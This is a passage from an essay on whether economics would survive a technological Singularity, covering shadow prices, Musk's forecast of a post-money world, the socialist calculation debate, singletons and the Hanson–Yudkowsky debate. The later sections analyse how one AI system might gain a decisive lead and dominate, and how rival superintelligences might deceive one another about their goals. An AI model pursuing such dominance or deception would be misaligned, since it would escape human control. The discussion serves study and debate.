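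Hanson compared the result to a wildfire sweeping through the cosmic commons and "turning most easy kindling into a residue of charcoal and ash". Resources that took longer to exploit would survive. Colonists would be so short of time that collecting most of a star's light might not be worthwhile, and the frontier could pass by and leave abundant energy unused.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Hanson noted that he had barely considered slower waves of colonists with other preferences, and that property rights or other coordination among colonies needed more study. Anders Sandberg argues in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection can act over many generations, while the long-range launches he and Armstrong described need only a few generations and use limited resources. Sandberg concedes that their design was not the fastest possible and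 that competition might change it. Hanson later wrote in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. With strong coordination, they could agree not to race, but they would still have to decide what to do with the galaxies.

### Scarcity also depends on what minds want

None of these limits would make anything scarce for a mind that already had all it could use. Economists measure how much a limit constrains a chooser by its shadow price, which is how much better the chooser could do with one more unit of the resource. A resource can have a shadow price even where nobody buys or sells anything.

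Suppose a mind has 100 units of energy to divide between mathematics and music. If it spends x units on mathematics and y on music, its total satisfaction is

3 ln x + ln y

The natural logarithm, ln, keeps rising as its input grows, but more and more slowly. This mind can therefore always use more energy, though each extra unit helps it less. One more unit adds about 3/x to its satisfaction if it goes to mathematics and about 1/y if it goes to music. Satisfaction is highest when these two gains are equal, so mathematics gets three times as much energy as music, with 75 units for mathematics and 25 for music.

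The shadow price is then 3/75 = 1/25 = 0.04. If the mind moved one unit from mathematics to music, it would lose about 0.0403 and gain about 0.0392, so it is better off keeping its current allocation.

If the mind has 1,000 units instead, it spends 750 on mathematics and 250 on music, and the shadow price falls to 0.004. The price keeps falling as the supply grows, but it stays above zero for any finite supply. Energy therefore stays scarce for such a mind, though the scarcity may not matter much. A mind with a trillion times as much energy would still have to choose how to divide it, but would barely notice losing one unit.

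The result is different if the mind's wants have a limit. Suppose it can use at most 50 units for mathematics and 20 for music. With 100 units it satisfies both wants and has 30 left over, so the shadow price of another unit is zero. Ending scarcity for this mind takes only 70 units. If its supply fell to 60, it would again have to choose between more mathematics and more music.

Omohundro's chess robot would always have a use for more resources, because it can always win another game. Even a robot that wanted to win just one game, but to make that win as likely as possible, could always use more computing power to become a little surer of winning. Its shadow price for computing power would be tiny but not zero. To limit its demand, its designer would have to give it a goal that counted a given chance of winning as good enough.

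Some goals might need nearby resources but have no further use for distant ones. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization that valued knowledge shared among all its members would gain little by settling galaxies too far away to communicate with. A civilization that cared only about how many happy beings existed would gain from settling every galaxy it could reach. People disagree about whether human wants have a limit.

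A mind with limited wants may have a neighbour that can always use more. If that neighbour can reach the 30 units that the first mind leaves idle, the two may have to trade, share or fight over them. One such neighbour is enough to make energy scarce again. If minds differ in how much they want, those that want the most have the strongest reason to take what nobody is using, so most of the resources within reach may end up with minds for which they are still scarce.

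## Would abundance make money unnecessary?

A mind that already has all it can use would pay nothing for more. Some technologists expect people to have that much after a Singularity, or even before one, and conclude that money will disappear. Their argument requires machines that can supply everything people want at almost no cost, but not unlimited energy or matter.

### The forecast of a world without money

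In *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suspected that money and trade matter to us mainly because material goods are still fairly scarce. He expected economic thinking to lose most of its importance once advanced technology made them plentiful. He also expected large corporations to resist a Singularity. People have vague goals that they adapt to circumstances, but a public corporation has the clear goal of maximising shareholder value, and a Singularity that abolished money, and perhaps shareholders too, would serve that goal badly. Corporations might therefore back an "AI Nanny", a global system of machine oversight that would hold off radical change and keep them in existence.

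Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, has since made the idea famous. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* reports that he told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within ten or twenty years and that money would eventually "stop being relevant". By July 2026 he had set a date, telling The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036, because people want money only for goods and services, and robots and AI would produce more of both than anyone could consume. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the reaction online.

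Musk's model comes from fiction. In Shimabukuro's (2025) informal transcript of the forum, Musk recommends the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain Banks, set in a spacefaring civilisation where people can have nearly anything they want and money no longer exists.

The forecast that abundance would make money unnecessary is more plausible than it sounds, because a good can become free while it is still scarce. Charging takes meters, bills and time. A café gives away tap water, even though the supply is limited, because billing for it would cost more than the water is worth. Even if energy always remained scarce, most things that machines make with it might be too cheap to charge for.

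Musk described how costs might fall that far in a November 2025 conversation with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He imagined robots that mine raw materials and make the chips and solar panels needed to build more robots. Nobody would earn wages at any stage. He thought production would then "decouple from the monetary system". He also thought the machines would run out of things to do for people, since people can eat only so much, and would start working for one another.

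### What money does

Economists usually give money three jobs:

- **Measure.** Prices in a common unit let a plumber compare an hour of her work with a sack of cement.
- **Medium of exchange.** She can sell her work to one person and buy cement from another, without having to find a cement seller who has a leaking pipe.
- **Store of value.** She can do the work this year and buy the cement next year.

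Abundance would reduce the need for a medium of exchange, because nobody has to trade for what they can take freely. It would also reduce the need to store value, since people save partly for fear of running short. A measure of value would be harder to do without. If electricity is limited, somebody has to decide whether a data centre or an aluminium smelter should have it, and that means comparing the two uses.

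Musk accepted such limits at the November forum, where he said that power, electricity and mass would still be constrained even after currency became irrelevant. His forecast therefore does not conflict with the physical argument for scarcity. He predicts that money will disappear as an institution, and he bases this on his view of what money is for.

He told Kamath that money is "an information system for labor allocation". On a desert island, he said, a trillion dollars would be useless because there would be no labour to allocate. By this reasoning, money would have no use if machines did all the work. But the island example shows only that money is useless without other people. Money also helps allocate things other than labour. Rents affect how people use land, and high electricity prices can lead a factory owner to shut down until evening.

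Musk also suggested that energy would become the "de facto currency". If people priced things in kilowatt-hours and paid one another with them, energy would be money, and no government could print more of it. Kamath objected that energy would be a poor store of wealth if solar satellites made it abundant. Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth, only "accumulate numbers" in a database.

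The Mises Institute, which promotes the free-market Austrian school of economics, thinks abundance would make money more necessary. Its *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* argues, in reply to Musk, that more complex production creates more opportunities for trade, and that entrepreneurs cannot plan complicated production without money to calculate with. This is a good argument about an economy of many independent firms, but it is weaker if a few owners run the whole chain from mine to robot, because they could move materials along it without selling them.

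### Cheques and falling prices

Musk argues that governments should simply "issue people cheques", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He does not fear inflation, because he expects output to grow faster than the supply of money. Economists often write the relationship as

P = M × V ÷ Y

where P is the general level of prices, M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year people spend each unit of it, and Y is output. Musk gave the example of a 1,000% increase in output, which makes Y eleven times as large. If the government doubled M and V stayed the same, prices would fall to 2/11 of their old level, or about 18%.

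The Mises Institute pointed out that Musk had left out people's wish to hold money, which this equation expresses through V. If people became cautious and held each dollar twice as long, V would halve and prices would fall to about 9%. But people who believed Musk would try to spend their money before 2036, which would raise V and prices.

His two predictions are therefore hard to reconcile. Falling prices make each dollar worth more. If prices fell to 18% of their starting level, $1,000 in cash would buy five and a half times as much. Money that buys more every year is an excellent store of value, and it would become useless only if people lacked nothing that it could buy. The Mises Institute also asked why a government should send cheques if money does not matter, but acknowledged that Musk may intend them only for the years before money becomes useless.

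### What people might still pay for

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Goertzel within a week in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (2012). He thought intelligent matter, influence over public policy, and land on Earth would keep their economic value. He added usable energy, certain chemical elements, and historical artefacts such as paintings by Vermeer.

He used "intelligent matter" to mean anything that thinks. Human brains were the only kind he knew of, but he expected people to be able to add more to themselves. Some would never feel they had enough, and as with energy, even one or two such people would make any finite supply scarce.

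Land is a simpler case. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of it, or roughly 1.8 hectares per living person, and much of that is ice or desert. Engineers might build more living space elsewhere. Hibbard mentioned the giant artificial ring around a star in Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld*, but thought that the energy needed would challenge even a post-Singularity world. A copy of the Bay of Naples would not satisfy a buyer who wants the real one, just as a perfect copy of a Vermeer painting would not satisfy a collector who wants the canvas that Vermeer touched.

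Influence over policy is scarce for a different reason. If everyone's influence doubled, nobody would have more say than before. Hibbard expected people to keep buying influence, openly or otherwise, and thought there might be interesting decisions to influence, such as whether and how to regulate the goals of superintelligent machines. But societies can forbid the sale of influence, as many do with votes, and then money could not buy it even though it would still be scarce.

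Hibbard's list is good evidence that people would still face economic choices. It is weaker evidence that they would still need money, because people can also allocate scarce things by lottery, inheritance, queueing or force.

### Musk's own fortune

Days after his interview with The Economist, Musk announced a payment service called X Money on his social network, saying "This is money". Fortune (2026) found this ironic, but it isn't really inconsistent, since a payment service can earn a great deal before 2036, and Musk told Kamath that he had wanted for 25 years to build a better "money database".

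The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu proposed a better test of what Musk believes. On 27 July he suggested that Musk pledge to give his wealth, then about $1 trillion, to charity by 2036. Lake (2026) reports in *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune* that an impartial body would have to approve the charities as effective and non-ideological. If money will be useless in 2036, the pledge would cost Musk almost nothing, so refusing would suggest that he doubts it will be. Musk replied that he was going to do "something along these lines" but did not elaborate.

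The test is imperfect because Musk's fortune is largely shares in his companies, which carry votes. He holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, and told The Economist that this was to make sure the company pursues a colony on Mars, even at the expense of short-term profit. Someone with every good they could want might still care who decides what the rockets are used for. Acemoglu also had this kind of power in mind when he argued that the pledge would reassure people worried about the political and social power of billionaires.

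Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who is also very optimistic about AI, qualified Musk's prediction, saying that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He thinks AI could produce enough for everyone to live comfortably, but that without government action a small elite might thrive while everyone else became less secure. Money would then matter a great deal to people who had none and could no longer earn it by working.

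Musk himself gave another reason for doubt. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the same interview, he says humans are unlikely to still be in control in ten years and compares our position to that of chimpanzees. If he is right, the machines will decide how much of the abundance reaches people. They would still have limited power and mass, so whatever they used on us would be unavailable for their own projects. The forecast that anyone can have anything they think of then depends on the machines' willingness to provide it.

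### Things valued for who made them

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects scarcity to move elsewhere. His *What will be scarce?*, published in April 2026, opens with the example of Starbucks. The company could have automated much of its coffee-making years ago, and it did try to run its cafés with fewer workers and more machines. It then decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited better seats and handwritten notes on cups with persuading customers to stay.

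Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where customers pay partly for human involvement. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. He expects it to grow as machines make everything else cheap, much as services grew after farming was mechanised. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat no less. Food became cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. But they still pay for food, which is a reason to doubt that abundance would abolish prices.

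Imas's evidence that people will want the human touch includes two sets of experiments. With Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that the experimenters would exclude some participants from getting it. The participants were anonymous and the exclusion was random, so they could not have been showing off or treating scarcity as a sign of quality. They seem to have just liked having what others could not. With Graelin Mandel, he asked people to bid for art prints. Being one of a kind raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had. Imas suggests that people assume anything involving AI can always be reproduced.

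The experiments measured what people today will pay for small purchases. They show that the preference exists, but not that it is strong enough to support a large part of a much richer economy. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that it is. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he imagined a Mongolian economist several centuries ago forecasting the effects of automation. The economist would have expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt, and to spend all their money on singers. We are vastly richer than those Mongolians, yet we spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Trammell expects advanced AI to speed up such invention.

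Imas replies that machine-made goods outsold handmade ones in the past because most households were too poor to pay extra, and that very rich people today buy plenty of handmade things. He does not insist that workers' share of total income will hold up, and accepts that a great deal of money may go to land, energy and computing. Both economists expect some things to remain scarce, but they disagree about which.

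After a Singularity, the relational sector would depend on people keeping a good deal of wealth. Imas said on the podcast that he saw no reason for an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. If machines owned nearly everything, there might still be human baristas, but their customers would own only a small share of the economy.

### Can people have enough?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) supposed that in a hundred years people would be, on average, eight times better off. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people's situation may be, and relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He thought that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But people might soon satisfy their absolute needs,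 in the sense that they would prefer to spend their remaining energies on non-economic purposes.

Keynes expected most people to need only about fifteen hours of work a week by now, but they work far longer. One explanation, offered in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. If so, he may have been right about how much people would need but wrong about who would get the money. Trammell's point about new inventions suggests that he was wrong about needs as well. Nobody in 1930 wanted a smartphone or an MRI scan, and a richer world may keep adding to what people consider necessary.

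Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a similar answer on stage with Musk in November 2025. He expected AI to make both of them busier because they had more ideas than time to pursue them. He then asked Musk to let him know just before currency stopped mattering.

Keynes's relative needs are a greater obstacle to abundance, because no increase in production can meet them. Economists call the things that meet these needs positional goods, which people value because others do not have them. If a hundred people all want to be among the ten best chess players in town, ninety will be disappointed, even if robot coaches make all of them better players. The best table in a restaurant and the house with the finest view are also positional goods.

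A positional good doesn't have to have a price. Chess players, for example, win their titles by beating other players. Money becomes useful when people can transfer such goods and want different ones. In Banks's Culture novel *Look to Windward* (2000), so many people want to attend the premiere of a great composer's symphony that they start trading favours for tickets, and the characters joke that they have reinvented money. The Culture can supply any number of perfect recordings, but only a limited number of people can attend the premiere.

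A society that gave away food, housing and medicine might still use something like money to allocate concert seats and seaside plots. It would matter much less than money does now, because nobody's survival would depend on it. Whether the people without tickets would accept the arrangement is a political question.

### Investing in a company that might abolish money

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has already raised this possibility with investors. It warned on its website that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as a donation, as heise online reported in *Investments are donations*. One reason it gave was that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The headline of NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* goes further than the warning, which expressed only uncertainty. The warning did not deter investors. NDTV reported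 it alongside a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and by July 2026 Musk was describing it as an $800 billion company.

Investors may have been quite reasonable to ignore the warning. If money became worthless, government bonds would be worthless too, so that possibility is no reason to prefer bonds to OpenAI. It does matter to someone choosing between investing money and spending it now.

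In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity* (2012), James Miller, an economist at Smith College, considered a company that could earn trillions for its investors by creating AGI but might also cause a Singularity that destroyed the value of money. He argued that its incentives would probably push it to act against society's interests. It might, for example, deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework designed to keep AGI friendly.

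A hypothetical example shows how such incentives can arise. Suppose a company has an 89% chance of failing, a 10% chance of making each share worth $1,500, and a 1% chance of causing a Singularity in which money is useless. A share is worth $150 on average. If a safety measure made a Singularity much more likely to go well but reduced the value of a successful share to $1,400, the average would fall to $140. The added safety wouldn't increase the financial return, because shares are worthless after any Singularity, good or disastrous. Investors' lives would depend on the outcome, as everyone's would, but each investor has so little effect on it that buying shares in the less careful company looks like the better investment.

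Miller and Goertzel both thought a company's success might make its shares worthless, but they disagreed about how companies would respond. Goertzel expected corporations to try to prevent a Singularity, and the example shows when they would have reason to. If the chance of a Singularity rose from 1% to 6%, and the chance of riches fell from 10% to 5%, a share would be worth only $75. Shareholders would then want the company to slow down, provided this would prevent the Singularity.

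Readers who commented on Goertzel's post doubted that companies would hold back progress, because any that did would lose to competitors. Goertzel answered that large corporations might act together once they saw that further progress would make money obsolete. Events so far support the commenters' view. In *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk recalls that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that this unintentionally sped up AI.

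## Would a single dominant mind have an economy?

Money, markets and wages all need at least two parties, so a world with one decision-maker is the hardest case for anyone who thinks economics would outlast a Singularity. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

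A singleton is defined by who holds final authority, not by how many minds there are. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on others. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, and a machine in charge might only keep the peace, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. People under such a singleton could still have shops, wages and a stock exchange.

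Economics is less clearly relevant if one superintelligence owns everything and makes every decision itself. It would have nobody to trade with, so there would be no market prices. It would also have no firms to compete with and no workers to pay, since machines would do its work and need only power.

The superintelligence would still have limited energy. It could not use the same power for both telescopes and thinking, so energy would have a shadow price, as it did for the mind that divided 100 units between mathematics and music. In this respect, it would be in the same position as Robbins's isolated man.

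The mind would therefore face economic choices, but it might not be able to make them well. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could run a whole economy from one place.

### The socialist calculation debate

After the First World War, the Viennese economist Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown that a government could run a complex economy from the centre, and that money would become unnecessary. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the debate over central planning to this claim. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, machines and factories could have no genuine market prices. A planner choosing between a long railway around a mountain and a short one through it has to compare steel with labour and explosives. Mises thought that without prices the planner could not tell which railway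 was cheaper.

In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. The board would raise a good's price when it ran short and lower it when a surplus built up. Factory managers would respond to these prices much as they respond to market prices.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued against the assumption that a central board could know enough to plan an economy. Much of what matters in an economy is hard to put into words, or is local or fleeting, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. Hayek wrote that the data for the whole society are never "given" to a single mind. Prices let people act without all that data. In his example, which Acemoglu (2023) quotes, people who use tin don't need to know why it has become scarcer, because the higher price is enough to make them use less.

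Lange later thought computers had settled the matter. In a 1967 essay, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela object that he mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023).

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that making one unit of electricity wears out 0.2 units of machinery, and making one unit of machinery takes 0.5 units of electricity. People want 80 units of electricity and 20 of machinery for their own use. The planner must then produce 100 units of electricity and 40 of machinery, because each industry uses up 20 units of the other's output. Wassily Leontief worked out the general method, which he expressed as

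x = Ax + d

where d is what people want, A is the table of inputs that each industry needs, and x is the total that each must produce.

A computer can solve this for millions of products. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that finding the best plan within fixed limits also gives a planner a number for each scarce input that works like a price (recounted in Fernández Salguero 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). These numbers would let the railway planner compare steel with labour, which answers much of Mises's objection. But Hayek's objection was about getting the figures. Somebody has to find out that the inputs are 0.2 and 0.5 and that people want 80 and 20, and notice when any of these changes.

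### How much would a superintelligence change?

Some people think AI has won the argument for central planners. The Financial Times wrote that a super-AI with access to the data from all our transactions "would surely bury Hayek". The economist Saifedean Ammous disagreed in *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), posted by the Property and Freedom Society. He thinks the main problem with central planning was always the absence of property rights, which Mises identified, rather than a lack of knowledge. Without an owner who gains or loses, he says, nobody can calculate profit and loss with real opportunity costs.

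This is a reasonable worry about officials who plan with other people's resources. It does not apply to a mind that plans for itself, because that mind would in effect be the owner and would bear all the losses from its mistakes.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. They model a company, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and several local managers. Headquarters can coordinate the branches, but each manager knows things about the neighbourhood that headquarters doesn't. If managers cannot pass on this knowledge, the company does best when they own their branches, as Hayek's argument suggests. AI changes this result because it can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and because it lets headquarters deal with many more branches at once.

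Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to do better if

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

where N is the number of branches and K is how many of them headquarters can handle. λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of an effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters.

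Suppose there are 100 branches and α is 0.5. If headquarters can handle only 10 of them, coordination must make local effort about 15 times as productive before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the figure falls to about 1.5. Some companies had already centralized decisions with much simpler software. In the 1980s, a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies worked out when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples, and the founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan rather than make it.

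A café chain is much simpler than an economy. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, has "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism from this model. He also points out that knowledge can move the other way, from headquarters to local owners. Headquarters has marketing and supply skills that are hard to write down, and if AI gave them to a local restaurant owner, she might no longer need a chain. His argument assumes that many people have and control powerful AI, so it applies to the years before a singleton, not to what a singleton could do.

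In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines also cited Hayek to argue that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence faces the same problem as central planning, because people acquire that knowledge through their work and hold it privately. DBx (2026) reproduces the statement from the Wall Street Journal.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people compete. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no planner could have found that demand in earlier data.

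The Walkman example does show that somebody had to try selling one, but not that rival firms had to. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, overrode the rest of his own company to do it. A superintelligence could also run experiments, perhaps far more than a market does, but it might lack a rival to expose its mistakes. Bostrom notes that a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them or copy what they do better, and that none of this can happen to a singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it for this reason.

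Simulations have not settled the question. Fernández Salguero compared a computer planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner's average loss, a combined score for failures such as unmet needs, pollution and corruption, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But he warns that the design favoured the planner. It had data on the inputs every industry needed, which the firms did not use. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm at all, so the market could hardly have supplied their products. The simulation also assumed that the planner never violated anyone's rights.

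Hayek's problem is about knowledge in other people's heads, so it matters whom the mind is planning for. If it cares only about its own projects, it doesn't need to find out what anyone else wants. It still has to learn about the world, but it can build sensors, and its own machines have no incentive to withhold information from it. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates the ideas of Mises's school in formal logic, covers only "flesh-and-blood policy agents" and excludes all-knowing planners. A superintelligence would fall somewhere between those agents and an all-knowing planner.

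If the mind plans for people, they may exaggerate their needs to get more, though a mind that could observe them closely might detect this. People may also want incompatible things. If half a valley's residents want a reservoir there and the other half want to keep their homes, a planner that knew exactly how strongly each resident felt would still have to decide how much each person's wishes should count. Greater intelligence does not settle that, and who would decide it is a political question.

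### One mind spread over great distances

Hayek also argued, according to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), that relevant knowledge often changes too quickly for a centre to collect it and use it in time. Faster computers can process information sooner, but they don't reduce the time a signal takes to travel. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so rovers there have to avoid rocks without help from Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give such delays as a reason why even an economy run entirely by AI might leave many decisions to machines on the spot.

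A superintelligence could use prices to coordinate such machines. Suppose one part of the mind does mathematics and another makes music, with the same wants as in the earlier example, and neither knows anything about the other. The centre has 100 units of energy and announces a price of 0.05 per unit. The mathematics part requests energy until one more unit would add only 0.05 to its satisfaction, which happens at 60 units. The music part stops at 20. Since 20 units are left over, the centre lowers the price to 0.04. The requests rise to 75 and 25, which uses all the energy.

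This is Lange's trial-and-error method, and it gives the best division of the energy without the centre learning what either part is doing. The price works much as it does for Hayek's users of tin, except that nobody pays it and neither part gains wealth. It is only a number that saves the centre from collecting everything the parts know. Because the parts share the same aims, they have no reason to ask for more than they need.

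Setting prices from the centre works less well as distances grow. A mind that lived in a swarm of machines around the Sun, at Mercury's distance, might wait more than six minutes for a signal to cross the swarm, but it could still adjust its prices several times an hour. A message to the nearest star and its reply would take about eight and a half years, so a price from the centre would be badly out of date when it arrived. It would also have little use, because moving energy between stars is so inefficient that each part of the mind would rely mostly on its own supply. Each part would still have to economise, like a household that never trades.

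It is also doubtful that such a mind would remain one mind. Parts that had to act for years without advice might develop different aims, which would give them reasons to bargain with or lie to one another. A singleton could guard against this by making its parts very resistant to change, but that might also make them slow to learn. In the very long run, the expansion of space would separate the parts permanently. Bostrom allows for many singletons in one universe if they are too far apart to affect one another.

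### How likely is it that one mind would dominate?

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw a long trend towards larger organisations, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. A singleton could also end arms races and prevent the scramble for empty galaxies that Hanson described. He thought better surveillance might help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography might make it harder. The historical trend is weak evidence, because the number of independent states has grown recently. The United Nations started with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193.

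Bostrom also mentioned a quicker route, in which one group gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, had already given reasons to doubt this in 1998, as one of thirteen commenters on Vinge's idea. He argued that a superintelligence could not change the world alone, because it would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own slower pace. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. More expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", with superintelligences joining the existing economy and speeding it up.

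More's argument makes it likely that economics would matter while a superintelligence was gaining power, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen afterwards. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, and a superintelligence that began by paying people to build its factories would need them less once it had the factories.

The fullest argument about whether one system could pull ahead is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their blog posts from late 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

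Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better.

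Yudkowsky answered that what a system produces can become part of the system. Recursive self-improvement would let an AI improve its own mind, whereas an engineer who builds a better computer mouse still has the same brain. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, had not.

They agreed on many of the factors that determine how far ahead a winner gets. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. Both outcomes have precedents. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other that may have arisen on Earth, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between the groups that adopted them. Hanson thought inequality was lower in these later cases mainly because information leaks much more easily than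 it used to.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about values. In comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky argued that if many agents could attack one another, they would waste huge resources on defence and then race to burn the cosmic commons. Hanson did not rule out wanting a singleton, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Yudkowsky protested that he had said nothing about war.

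Hanson was still skeptical in 2016, when he compared the scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot" and gave fifteen reasons to doubt it (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). One was that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research. Yudkowsky developed his side in a 2013 technical report. *Foom & Doom 1* describes his scenario as one in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

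Events since then have partly supported each of them. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It made an enormous difference, which counts against Hanson's point about design. But competitors were soon using it too, and that is the kind of leak he expected. METR's finding that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic supports Yudkowsky's mechanism, though the speedup happened at a large company with huge amounts of computing power and several strong rivals, not in a small team.

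*The Polarity Problem* compares how fast the first powerful system gains power with how long the second takes to appear. Suppose the second starts six months later and grows at the same rate. If each system's resources double every year, the first will stay about 1.4 times as strong as the second. If they double every month, it will stay 64 times as strong, which might be enough to stop its rival altogether. A faster Singularity therefore makes a singleton more likely, unless information leaks quickly enough to shorten the gap.

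### Trade, merge or fight

Even if several superintelligences arose, they might not stay separate. In *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts and cope with not knowing what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have to make sure that managers and staff act in the new company's interests. Dai thought that AI systems could merge without this problem by building a new AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, checking its design once, and handing over everything they owned. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

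Dai thought that minds unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals could agree to adopt a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done it. This might not produce a singleton, because once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to trust.

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander of how rivals might settle their differences. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would use up resources that they could have made into paperclips and thumbtacks, and either AI might lose everything.

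Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI are disputing 100 units of matter. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner, and the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning. On average, war would bring the paperclip AI 48 units and the thumbtack AI 32. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the paperclip AI more than 48 units but less than 68. They would still have to agree on a figure in that range, and each would have a reason to appear stronger than it was.

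A merged mind that gave paperclips a weight of 60% and thumbtacks 40% would divide matter 60 to 40 if the value of each product grew logarithmically, so that each extra item added less than the last. But if every item added as much value as the first, the mind would score highest by making only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would refuse to merge on those terms. It might accept a fixed share of the matter, or a weighted coin toss that gave it a 40% chance of deciding how to use all of it.

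The weights would reflect what each side could have gained by fighting or holding out. Economists study this kind of bargaining, so economics could help explain what a merged mind wanted even though it had nobody to trade with.

Hanson had hoped that advanced robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai later replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that if the robots can merge, they will not need laws among themselves.

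The weakest part of the argument for merging is its assumption that each side can know what the other really wants. Today's AI systems have no written list of goals to average, and researchers cannot yet reliably read a system's aims from its inner workings. More advanced minds may be able to do so, or may redesign themselves so that others can check their aims. But an AI could gain by showing its rival false goals, and the better it was at deception, the less its rival could trust what it saw. Superintelligences that could not verify one another's aims would have to fight or make deals that did not depend on trust, such as exchanging goods a little at a time.

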